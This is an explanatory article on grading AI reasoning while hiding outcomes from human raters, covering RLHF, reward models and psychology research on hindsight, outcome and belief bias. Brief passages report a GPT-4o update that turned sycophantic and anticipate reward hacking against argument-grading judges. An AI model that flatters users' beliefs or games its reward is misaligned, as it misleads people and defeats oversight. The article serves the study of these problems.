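# Hiding Outcomes from Human Raters So That They Grade Reasoning

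## What raters see and what they are asked to grade

Outcome-blind rating is a way of grading an AI system's reasoning while hiding from the grader some or all of what the reasoning led to. People tend to score an argument higher when they agree with its conclusion, and a decision higher when they know it turned out well. Outcome-blind rating is meant to counter this known bias by giving raters only the reasoning to grade. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from scores that people give to their answers, so a bias in the scores can affect how a model behaves.

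### How ratings train a model

A language model is first trained to predict text. The classic method for then turning it into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages. First, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. Second, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people compare them, and the developers train another model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Third, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from a reference version. The reward model replaces the raters in this last stage because they could not read every answer that training produces.

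OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop more plainly. The model responds to a prompt, the response is rated, and the model is updated so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI published this after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to tell people what they already believe or want to hear. OpenAI suspected that part of the problem was a new signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers.

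A rater typically reads a prompt with two answers side by side and marks which is better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an 8-point scale from Anthropic's early work that forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before they train the reward model on it. The winning answer was only judged better than the other one, so both may be wrong. The win or loss also doesn't show why the rater preferred that answer.

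To turn these wins and losses into scores, developers use a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert gives in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer to a given prompt. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices that raters made. The score therefore combines everything that influenced those choices. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length among these influences, along with the rater's psychology, culture and interface. The score also reflects any liking for the answer's conclusion, and the formula can't separate that from the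 other influences.

This training no longer relies only on human comparisons. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from the single pipeline of 2022 to recipes in which a program checks the model's answers, and then to the common but not universal 2026 practice of training many specialist models and merging them into one. Developers still pay for human judgments. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 describes workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Their judgments matter most where no program can check the answer, as with an essay, a policy question or a piece of advice.

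### Three things called "outcome"

The word "outcome" covers three things. The *conclusion* is the answer or recommendation that a piece of reasoning ends with. The *answer key* is the answer known to be correct, which whoever runs the rating can show or withhold. The *consequence* is what happened after someone acted on an answer or decision. Most raters always see a conclusion, sometimes see an answer key, and almost never see a consequence.

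The rater's prior belief belongs on a separate list because the rater brings it to the task, and no redesign of the screen will remove it. The designer can, however, control whether the rater sees anything to apply it to.

Conclusions, answer keys and consequences lead raters into different errors. Raters judge an argument to be stronger when its conclusion fits what they already think, which psychologists call belief bias. A rater with no opinion on the matter could read the same conclusion safely. A rater with an answer key can check that the last line matches and accept a faulty step before it. The key can also cause hindsight bias, in which people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was, so that an honest mistake looks careless. Knowing the consequences of a decision causes hindsight bias too, along with outcome bias, which is judging the same decision as better or worse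 because of how it turned out. Psychologists have produced all three biases in experiments. Decision analysts have insisted since the 1960s that a decision's quality is fixed when someone makes it, because luck affects the result.

### Grading steps and hiding outcomes are separate choices

The designer of a rating task has to decide what the rater grades and what the rater sees. The rows of the table below are the two things a rater can grade. The columns add one kind of outcome at a time to what the rater sees.

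| | Reasoning only | Reasoning and conclusion | Reasoning, conclusion and answer key | Reasoning, conclusion and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater grades the steps** | Outcome-blind rating in its strictest form | Checking each step of a complete answer | Marking a worked solution with the key on the desk | Reviewing how someone reached a past decision |
| **Rater grades the result** | Impossible, as there is no result to grade | Judging a recommendation before anyone acts on it | Marking an answer right or wrong | Judging a recommendation by what followed |

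Grading steps and hiding outcomes are separate choices. A mathematics teacher who marks every line of a proof with the answer key in view grades steps and hides nothing. A board that approves a plan before anyone knows how it will go judges the plan without seeing its consequences, and may never look at the reasoning behind it. In ordinary comparison, raters judge which answer is better, and each rater decides how much weight to give the quality of the reasoning and the appeal of the result.

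Machine learning terminology makes it easy to confuse what raters see with what they are asked to grade. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines outcome supervision as feedback based on a final result, and process supervision as feedback on each individual step. Both definitions specify what the rater grades but not what the rater can see.

An example in *The spectrum* (2022), an early case for supervising process by the research organisation Ought, shows how what raters see can be confused with what they grade. Ought imagined an AI adviser for business decisions. In the outcome-based version, developers train the adviser on business returns, so it learns actions that look good in hindsight. In the process-based version, it imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight. Much of the difference is in what is known at the time of grading,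 though the label "process-based" suggests a difference in what is graded. The supervisor judges the action before the returns come in and could do so without grading the adviser's reasoning, although Ought did want the supervisor to have AI tools for a thorough evaluation beforehand.

### A rater who dislikes roundabouts

Suppose a town is deciding whether to replace the traffic lights at a crossroads with a roundabout, and someone asks a language model for advice. The rater who will compare two of the model's answers thinks roundabouts are dangerous.

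Answer A is against building the roundabout, on the grounds that a driver in the next town had a bad crash on one last year and people find them confusing, so they must be unsafe. Answer B is for building it, on the grounds that the worst crashes at this crossroads happen when one car hits another side-on at speed, that a roundabout slows every car and makes such collisions much less likely, and that the minor bumps it may cause instead rarely put anyone in hospital. B's argument is better, but the rater thinks its conclusion is wrong.

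| Version of the task | What the rater sees | What can distort the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rating | Both arguments and both recommendations | Prior belief favours A |
| Conclusion removed | Both arguments, without the recommendations | Prior belief, if the rater guesses which side each argument is on |
| Answer key supplied | Both full answers, and expert findings that roundabouts are safer | B gains by agreeing with the experts, however it argues |
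| Consequences supplied | Both full answers, and accident figures from after the town built the roundabout | B rises or falls with the figures |

Under ordinary rating, the rater may well pick A without feeling that they are cheating, because the crash in the next town feels more concrete than the claim about side-on collisions. The reward model is then trained on one more example of a weak argument winning.

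Removing the conclusion reduces the influence of the rater's belief about it, but cutting the last sentence is not enough. Any reader can infer the conclusion of an argument about slower cars and fewer hospital visits. This is usually called leakage, the rater's ability to work out a hidden outcome from what is still visible.

The experts' findings directly correct the rater's mistaken belief, which is a real benefit. The drawback is that they don't help the rater choose between B and a third answer that recommends the roundabout because the mayor likes roundabouts and they look modern. Both answers agree with the experts equally well, so a rater who grades by that agreement has no reason to prefer either.

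Accident figures are harder to assess. Suppose there are two serious crashes in the first winter, both on ice. B's argument hasn't changed, but it now looks reckless, which is as undeserved as the credit it would have received after a winter without crashes. But the crashes might also lead the rater to notice a steep approach road that B ignored despite having every chance to consider it. They would then have revealed a real flaw in B's reasoning that a rater without the figures would probably have missed.

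### The proposal at its strongest

The case for outcome-blind rating is strongest for questions whose answers nobody can check. Raters see the reasoning but not the conclusion, the answer key or the consequences, and they grade how good the reasoning is. If the hiding works, a rater who hates roundabouts and a rater who loves them should give the same argument the same grade. The reward model then can't learn the raters' preferred conclusions from their grades, and the language model gets no reward for flattering the raters' opinions. Ought gave two more reasons not to train on results. Results on long-range questions, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years, arrive too late to train on, and a system that learns from a measure of results has an incentive to game the measure.

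The strongest recent support is a dataset built on the idea that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, AI safety, politics and other fields, and graded them by hand from 0 to 1. One position concerns the old problem of whether a moral "ought" can follow from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two of the critiques reach the same verdict, that the argument fails to get an "ought" out of facts. One locates the hidden "ought" in the first premise, which is a mistake, because that premise only reports what someone believes. Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. The other locates it in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs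 true endorses the moral ones as well, and it received 0.95, 1 and 1. So people can give opposite grades to arguments that share a conclusion. (The AI model Claude Opus 4, asked to grade the mistaken critique, gave it 0.9.)

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether raters agreed. Four raters scored the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, two others scored some of them, and the group then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing the differences. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. Raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. The proposal depends on raters separating these two judgments, but this is a single critique, the raters were practised at this kind of argument, and much of the agreement came after discussion. Cooper and colleagues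 concluded that grading arguments substantially reduces subjectivity but doesn't remove it.

### Two questions it must survive

The dataset does not show whether raters can judge reasoning without seeing the outcome. Its raters could not see where a critique came from, but they could see what it concluded, so they showed only that they could set a conclusion aside. Their hardest disagreements to resolve were often about what a text was meant to establish. How central a critique is to a position depends on what raters take the position's conclusion to be, and Cooper and colleagues argue that an argument is easier to grade with more context around it. Hiding the conclusion removes some of that context. It can also remove a warning, since a rater who sees a plainly wrong final answer knows there is an error somewhere above it.

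A model trained this way might also learn to argue better without reasoning better. Raters who can't see the outcome can't reward the model for reaching a popular conclusion, but they can still reward it for arguing persuasively. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the way a case is argued can sway people. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective mystery, in which one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. They then had to say who did it, without having been told the answer. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches, sometimes the true accusation and sometimes the false one, to exploit a weakness in human judgment. They used jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, for instance, but kept to the facts of the story. On average, verdicts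 moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

No single technique had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure describes rhetoric selected because it works. This limits how far the figure applies to ordinary writing, but the selection is fairly similar to training, which also selects whatever raises the score.

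Replacing the human grader with an AI does not remove the difficulty. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach a model to grade arguments from the same dataset of critiques. Before this training, the model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the AI-written critiques that a human expert had scored at 0.1 or below, compared with 10% of equally poor critiques written by people. Part of this gap may exist because other AI judges had helped select the AI-written critiques for the dataset. After training, the model gave none of the poor critiques a score that high. The researchers have not yet trained a model to write arguments that this judge scores highly. They expect that anyone who does will face a major challenge from reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores through behaviour its designer did not want.

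## How a known result changes the grade given to a decision

Most of the evidence that a known result distorts grading comes from psychology and medicine, and much of it is older than language models. Researchers usually write an account of a decision, change only the ending, and compare the grades that people give each version. Because the decision is the same in both versions, any difference in the average grade comes from the ending.

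### A result looks more likely once people know it

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group then estimated the chances of four possible endings. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading one more sentence, which presented one of those endings as what had happened. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four were misinformed.

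In a study by Fischhoff, English-speaking students who knew no ending gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. False endings also raised estimates. Students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among students who knew no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

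Students' beliefs about the ending also affected which facts they thought had mattered. One fact in the account was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who knew no ending rated its importance at 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. This matters for grading reasoning because a rater has to judge whether an argument focused on the right facts.

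In his other two experiments, Fischhoff tried telling people to disregard the ending. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened, and the reported ending still gained 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess what uninformed students had answered, and it gained 8.7. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8. Fischhoff thought the most likely explanation was that people work an ending into their understanding of the event as soon as they hear it, often without noticing, and then cannot take it out.

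Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the result with 890 people, finding an average effect of d = 0.60. Here d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and only a small effect of 0.12 when they combined all their comparisons. The second failure, from 2024, has almost the same wording and also concerns depressive symptoms, so the two may share data. Either way, the size of the bias in this task is uncertain. A Dutch study described below found the bias more clearly in doctors judging cases from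 their own field.

### The same decision, with the odds in writing

After a patient dies, hindsight bias alone could lead raters to grade the surgeon's decision lower, because it makes the danger look more obvious than it was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether a bad result would lower the grade even when raters had the odds in writing.

In one experiment, 20 students read 15 short accounts of medical decisions and graded each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. One account describes a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to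 go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the account, and the man dies in the other.

The students gave the physician's decision an average grade of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. When the patient made the decision himself, the gap was smaller, with averages of 1.00 and 0.75. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the grade by an average of 0.70. The design probably understated the effect because every student saw both endings, and many said they had remembered their earlier grade and repeated it.

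A student might still suspect that a physician knew more than the account mentioned. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets, in which a fair roulette wheel determined the result, so nobody could have known more. A man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected their grades when he took the $200. They gave that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

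Baron and Hershey offered several explanations. People may be overapplying a rule that usually works, since bad results often follow from bad decisions. A result may also draw attention to the arguments that fit it, so that a death on the operating table makes the 8% risk of death seem more important. To test the second idea, they asked students to rate the importance of arguments for and against each decision. Students gave more weight to arguments that fit the result when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when a patient had. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference.

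Outcome bias and hindsight bias can combine, but they are separate errors, and researchers measure them with separate tests. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reports that people's scores on tests of different biases correlate only weakly. A method that corrects one bias may not correct the other. For example, giving raters the true odds leaves little room for hindsight bias, but Baron and Hershey's students had the odds and the result still affected their grades.

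### The 2023 replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, a much larger sample than the earlier twenty students. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. Each person read only one version, which is closer to ordinary life, where a reviewer sees only the outcome that occurred. Participants had to answer four questions about the case correctly, including one on the death rate, before they could start grading.

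| Who decided to operate | Average grade after success | Average grade after failure | Effect in 2023 (d) | Effect in 1988 (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

In the wording of the 1988 scale, the grade for the physician's decision fell from nearly "correct, all things considered" to about midway between a toss-up and "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". People's grades also varied more after a failure (standard deviation 1.47) than after a success (0.81). The effects for the two years are not strictly comparable, because the students in 1988 could remember their earlier grades and repeat them. The replication also used only one medical story, so its large effects may not carry over to other kinds of decisions.

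Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether they *should* take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average answer was above 4 in all four groups. Much of the effect may therefore reflect a considered view that results are part of what makes a decision good, rather than a slip. By contrast, when Baron and Hershey put the question to eight students in 1988, seven said that outcomes should not count.

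The 2023 answers may not be entirely reliable. People were asked the question after they had graded, when they may have wanted to defend their grades. Those who had read about a success also thought outcomes mattered slightly more than those who had read about a failure did. And when Aiyer and colleagues asked people to explain their grades, only about one in six mentioned the outcome, which would be surprising if most had counted it as a matter of policy.

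Only 44 people said that outcomes probably or definitely should not count, and they showed the bias too. Their average rating was 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64). With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Still, these are the people whose ratings were plainly wrong by their own standard, and the seven students from 1988 did the same.

Raters hired to grade reasoning alone may let the result affect their grades even if they agree that it shouldn't. Many others may not agree, and telling them to ignore the result means asking them to change their minds about what a good decision is.

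### Experts reviewing cases in their own field

Professional training does not remove the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study and judged the care by their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent and rose by 28 when a permanent injury became temporary.

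Neither the bypass studies nor this one included people who were told no outcome, so they cannot show whether a good outcome raises a grade or a bad one lowers it. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*. They sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, and randomly chose whether a doctor read a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The table gives the share of doctors who called the care adequate in three of the cases. The label after each case is the quality of care it was meant to illustrate.

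| Case | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, nearly all the distortion came from the bad outcome, which cut the share of favourable judgments almost in half. Doctors who weren't told the outcome graded much like those who read a good one. In the chest pain case, the good outcome distorted the grades. The care was poor, and 92% of the doctors who weren't told the outcome called it inadequate, but fewer did so after reading a good outcome. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors all recognised the bad outcome there as a rare misfortune.

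The same doctors showed hindsight bias when Plaum and colleagues asked them how likely a bad ending had been. For abdominal pain, the average answer was 15% among doctors who read no ending and 32% among those who read a bad one. Hindsight bias is hard to separate from outcome bias in this study because some doctors may have marked the care down for missing a danger they thought had been obvious. Years of experience made no difference to the grades.

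A smaller study of parents also found that knowing the result can distort grades in either direction. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019) had 46 parents grade other parents' decisions to go against expert advice about a child. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average grade was 2.6 after a bad result, 3.4 with no result and 4.2 after a good one. The result mattered least when the advice was to vaccinate. Parents graded the refusal below 2 whether or not the child came to harm, though a good result still raised the grade slightly. Like the headache case, this suggests that a result has less influence when raters are already sure what they think of the decision.

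In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) found that asking reviewers to comment on the reasoning rather than the result doesn't stop the result from affecting the grade. They gave 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors six accounts of a trainee's diagnosis. In one, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never considers a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or gets worse because the problem was a clot. Across the six cases, supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average moved from a pass to a fail.

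Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the diagnostic process, so a reader would have taken them for a careful review of the trainee's reasoning. Supervisors graded each trainee again after writing their comments, but the extra reflection hardly changed the scores.

The experiment shows that the supervisors graded inconsistently, but not which group was wrong. The trainee overlooked the alternative diagnosis in both versions, so supervisors who read the bad ending were criticising a real fault, and the good ending may have misled the lenient ones. The same limit applies to every study that compares good and bad endings without an independent standard for the decision.

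Outcomes can also leak to expert witnesses in court, as they did in the roundabout example. A negligence case exists because someone came to harm, so the witness can guess much of the outcome even if nobody mentions it.

### When a result is fair evidence

It can be sensible to judge a decision by its result. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, took up the question of when the practice is justified, and a small calculation gives the core of an answer. Suppose that good decisions succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time, and that a rater who knows nothing else thinks a decision equally likely to be good or bad. Then it fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the decision was good:

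$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.2$$

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 good decisions and 100 bad ones, 10 good ones and 40 bad ones fail, so 10 of the 50 failures, or 20%, were good decisions. Success is weaker evidence in this example. Of the 150 successes, 90 were good decisions, so a success raises the chance that the decision was good from 50% to only 60%. A rater who marks failures down by more than they mark successes up is therefore not necessarily unfair.

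All of this depends on the rater being in the dark. In their 1988 paper, Baron and Hershey separated what only the decider knew from what the decider and the judge both knew. A result is useful as a clue to the first kind of information. If an operation fails, perhaps the surgeon had seen a warning sign that the file leaves out. But suppose the judge already knows everything the surgeon knew. In the bypass case, that means both of them know that the patient has an 8% chance of dying. The chance is 8% whether the judge would call the decision good or bad, so the calculation becomes:

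$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{death}) = \frac{0.08 \times 0.5}{0.08 \times 0.5 + 0.08 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

A judge who already knows the odds learns nothing more about the quality of the decision from the patient's death. Baron and Hershey put the odds in writing for this reason, and could therefore call any remaining effect of the outcome a bias. Results can still inform later decisions. Someone who draws cards from an unknown deck learns how many are red, and a hospital that counts deaths learns whether 8% is the right figure. The new figure should change future decisions, but not the grade of a past decision that rested on the best figure available at the time.

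A rater can have all the information and still fail to use it. The supervisors who passed the trainee were given the same symptoms as those who did not pass the trainee. After a bad result, a rater may notice a fact they had missed, like the steep road in the roundabout example, but raters risk searching for faults only after failures.

Raters of AI answers rarely know as much as the judge in the bypass case. The written answer may leave out facts that influenced it, and raters may not know the subject well enough to notice. Baron and Hershey noted that judging by results is especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. That is an argument for hindsight feedback, in which raters grade an AI's answer after seeing its consequences.

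### Answering for results or for the way of deciding

The same arithmetic applies to how organisations hold people to account. They can make someone answer for results (outcome accountability) or for how they reached a decision (process accountability). Outcome accountability is much easier to justify when there are many results to judge. If someone makes ten separate decisions that are either all good or all bad, then on the figures above, nine successes raise the chance that they were good from 50% to about 91%, and seven successes lower it to about 21%. A manager could learn this without understanding any of the decisions, and a persuasive explanation could not change the record.

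People treat a single result as if it were a long record. Baron and Hershey found that students were more willing to let someone decide on their behalf after one good outcome, even though they knew everything the decider had known. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's trust in financial agents depended on the results of risky investments, although chance alone determined those results. They also cite research showing that basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the margin was too narrow to be informative. This can lead them to abandon a sound strategy.

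Process accountability avoids rewarding people for luck, but it needs reviewers who can judge a process on its merits. The supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' study could not do so consistently once they knew the outcome. Changing what reviewers attend to first may help. Aiyer and colleagues describe work by Sezer and colleagues in which outcome bias weakened when people were prompted to focus on the decider's intentions before they graded the decision.

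Hospitals also tend to choose cases for review because they ended badly, so they miss poor care that ended well. Plaum and colleagues recommend that hospitals review cases whatever their outcome. This would have given reviewers a chance to catch the poor care in their chest-pain case when the patient recovered, although almost a quarter of the doctors who read the good ending still called the care adequate.

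## How an agreeable conclusion changes the grade given to an argument

Unlike outcome bias, belief bias can occur when the rater doesn't know the result, as long as the rater has a view on the argument's conclusion. Psychologists have mostly studied it with syllogisms, in which two premises are supposed to establish a conclusion. Researchers can use logic to check whether the conclusion follows, so they can tell which grades are wrong, as researchers could not in many of the studies of medical decisions.

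### A false conclusion that follows and a true one that doesn't

If no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, then some cigarettes (the inexpensive ones) are not addictive. This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but hardly anyone believes the conclusion.

The same premises do not show that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because they could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world. An argument that draws this conclusion from them is invalid, even though everyone knows the conclusion is true.

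In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave problems like these to students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most students read the premises in a passage of about 80 words, written like a news article. They had to assume that everything in it was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how many said yes.

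| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. Validity made more difference in the other two, but students still accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions slightly more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. The bias remained in the third experiment even though the instructions stressed twice that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically.

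Validity also affected acceptance more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the third experiment, it raised acceptance by 47 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions and 24 for believable ones. Psychologists have argued about the reason ever since.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that people read the conclusion first and, if they believe it, accept it without checking the argument. They go back to the premises only if they don't believe it. This would explain why validity made no difference to the acceptance of believable conclusions in the first experiment, but Evans and colleagues found little support for it when they asked students to think aloud. Students mentioned the conclusion and then returned to the premises on 31% of problems with unbelievable conclusions and 27% of those with believable ones. That difference is too small to account for the gap in acceptance.

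People may instead check both kinds of argument but look for different things. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) describe several theories of this type in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. In these theories, a reader who likes the conclusion looks for a way that it and the premises could all be true, and stops after finding one. A reader who dislikes the conclusion looks for a way that the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Such a case exists only if the argument is invalid, so looking for one helps people to reject bad arguments without making them reject good ones. In a related theory, people rely on belief only when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion, because they don't realise that an argument is invalid if its conclusion is merely possible.

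The third explanation is that people check every argument equally well but demand less before they call one valid when its conclusion is agreeable. A teacher might read every essay with the same care and still set a lower pass mark for the pupils she likes.

### Better reasoning or a lower threshold?

Signal detection theory is a way of separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose that each argument leaves the reader with an impression of its strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader says "valid" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. If both groups vary equally, the formula for the reader's ability to tell them apart is:

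$$d' = z(\text{share of valid arguments accepted}) - z(\text{share of invalid arguments accepted})$$

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A reader with a d′ of 1 and a threshold midway between the averages accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the same reader becomes more lenient and lowers the threshold by 1.5 standard deviations, the figures become 98% and 84%, and the gap shrinks to 14 points, which looks like a decline in logical ability even though d′ is still 1.

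Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that psychologists had spent three decades misreading a change in people's threshold for accepting arguments as a change in their ability to reason. They asked people to rate their confidence on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid", which shows how acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments rise together as the threshold falls. The usual analysis assumed that plotting one rate against the other gives a straight line, but the ratings gave a curve, as signal detection theory predicts. Once they allowed for the curve, they found that a believable conclusion lowered the threshold but didn't affect people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

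Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that a straight line fit the plain "valid" or "invalid" answers that most earlier studies had collected, and that belief affected more than just the threshold. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes sided with Dube's group in *Belief bias is response bias* (2019) after two further experiments. In one, each person saw only believable conclusions or only unbelievable ones, and believability still shifted the threshold but not ability.

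The largest analysis supports the threshold explanation on average, but with an important exception. Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and estimated the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones at 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. With a threshold midway between the averages for valid and invalid arguments, those estimates correspond to about 62% and 63% correct.

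They then looked at 182 people who also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The 111 who solved at least one puzzle reasoned better about unbelievable conclusions (1.38) than believable ones (0.91), or roughly 75% correct compared with 68%. The 71 who solved none scored about the same on both (0.49 and 0.55). Similarly, earlier work summarised in *The neural correlates of belief bias* found that belief affected accuracy as well as the threshold when people with higher cognitive ability had unlimited time to judge complex syllogisms.

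If believing a conclusion only lowers the threshold for accepting an argument, hiding the conclusion removes a bias without losing any useful checking. But if careful readers reason better when a conclusion looks wrong, hiding it removes a prompt to check, and it does so for the raters a developer would most like to hire. How much checking is lost depends on what these raters do when they can't tell whether they agree with an argument. They might examine every argument as closely as they now examine unwelcome ones, or as loosely as they now examine welcome ones. Comparing believable with unbelievable conclusions can't show which they would do.

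Results from the students who thought aloud suggest that hiding the conclusion could help. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, 70% of those who mentioned only the conclusion rejected the argument in line with their belief, compared with 30% of those who started from the premises. Hiding the conclusion would force everyone to start from the premises. However, the students chose their own approach, and those who started from the premises may have been better at logic.

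The conclusion of a syllogism also can't be hidden, because a rater has to see it to judge whether it follows. The closest alternative is to replace the syllogism's terms with letters, so that the conclusion becomes "some C are not A". The rater then knows what the argument has to establish but has no opinion about whether it is true.

### Ordinary arguments and evidence

Raters of AI answers mostly read ordinary arguments, and the evidence that belief affects scrutiny is clearer for these. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) asked 54 students to rate short arguments for and against positions on seven issues, including the death penalty, and timed how long they took. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because courts may sentence innocent people to death. Across this and a second experiment, people spent longer on arguments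 that contradicted their beliefs, raised more objections to them and rated them as weaker.

Edwards and Smith think that people search their memory for material against an argument when it is unwelcome. This can uncover real flaws, but people don't search the same way when a welcome argument has those flaws. A rater who compares two answers this way may choose the worse one even if every fault they find is real.

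In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) measured how much belief affects the grade given to an argument, compared with the argument's quality. They asked 112 Americans how far they agreed with eight political claims, then showed them a 75-word argument for each. Half the arguments were consistent, and the other half included evidence against their own conclusion. Participants graded how well the evidence supported the conclusion, from 1 to 6.

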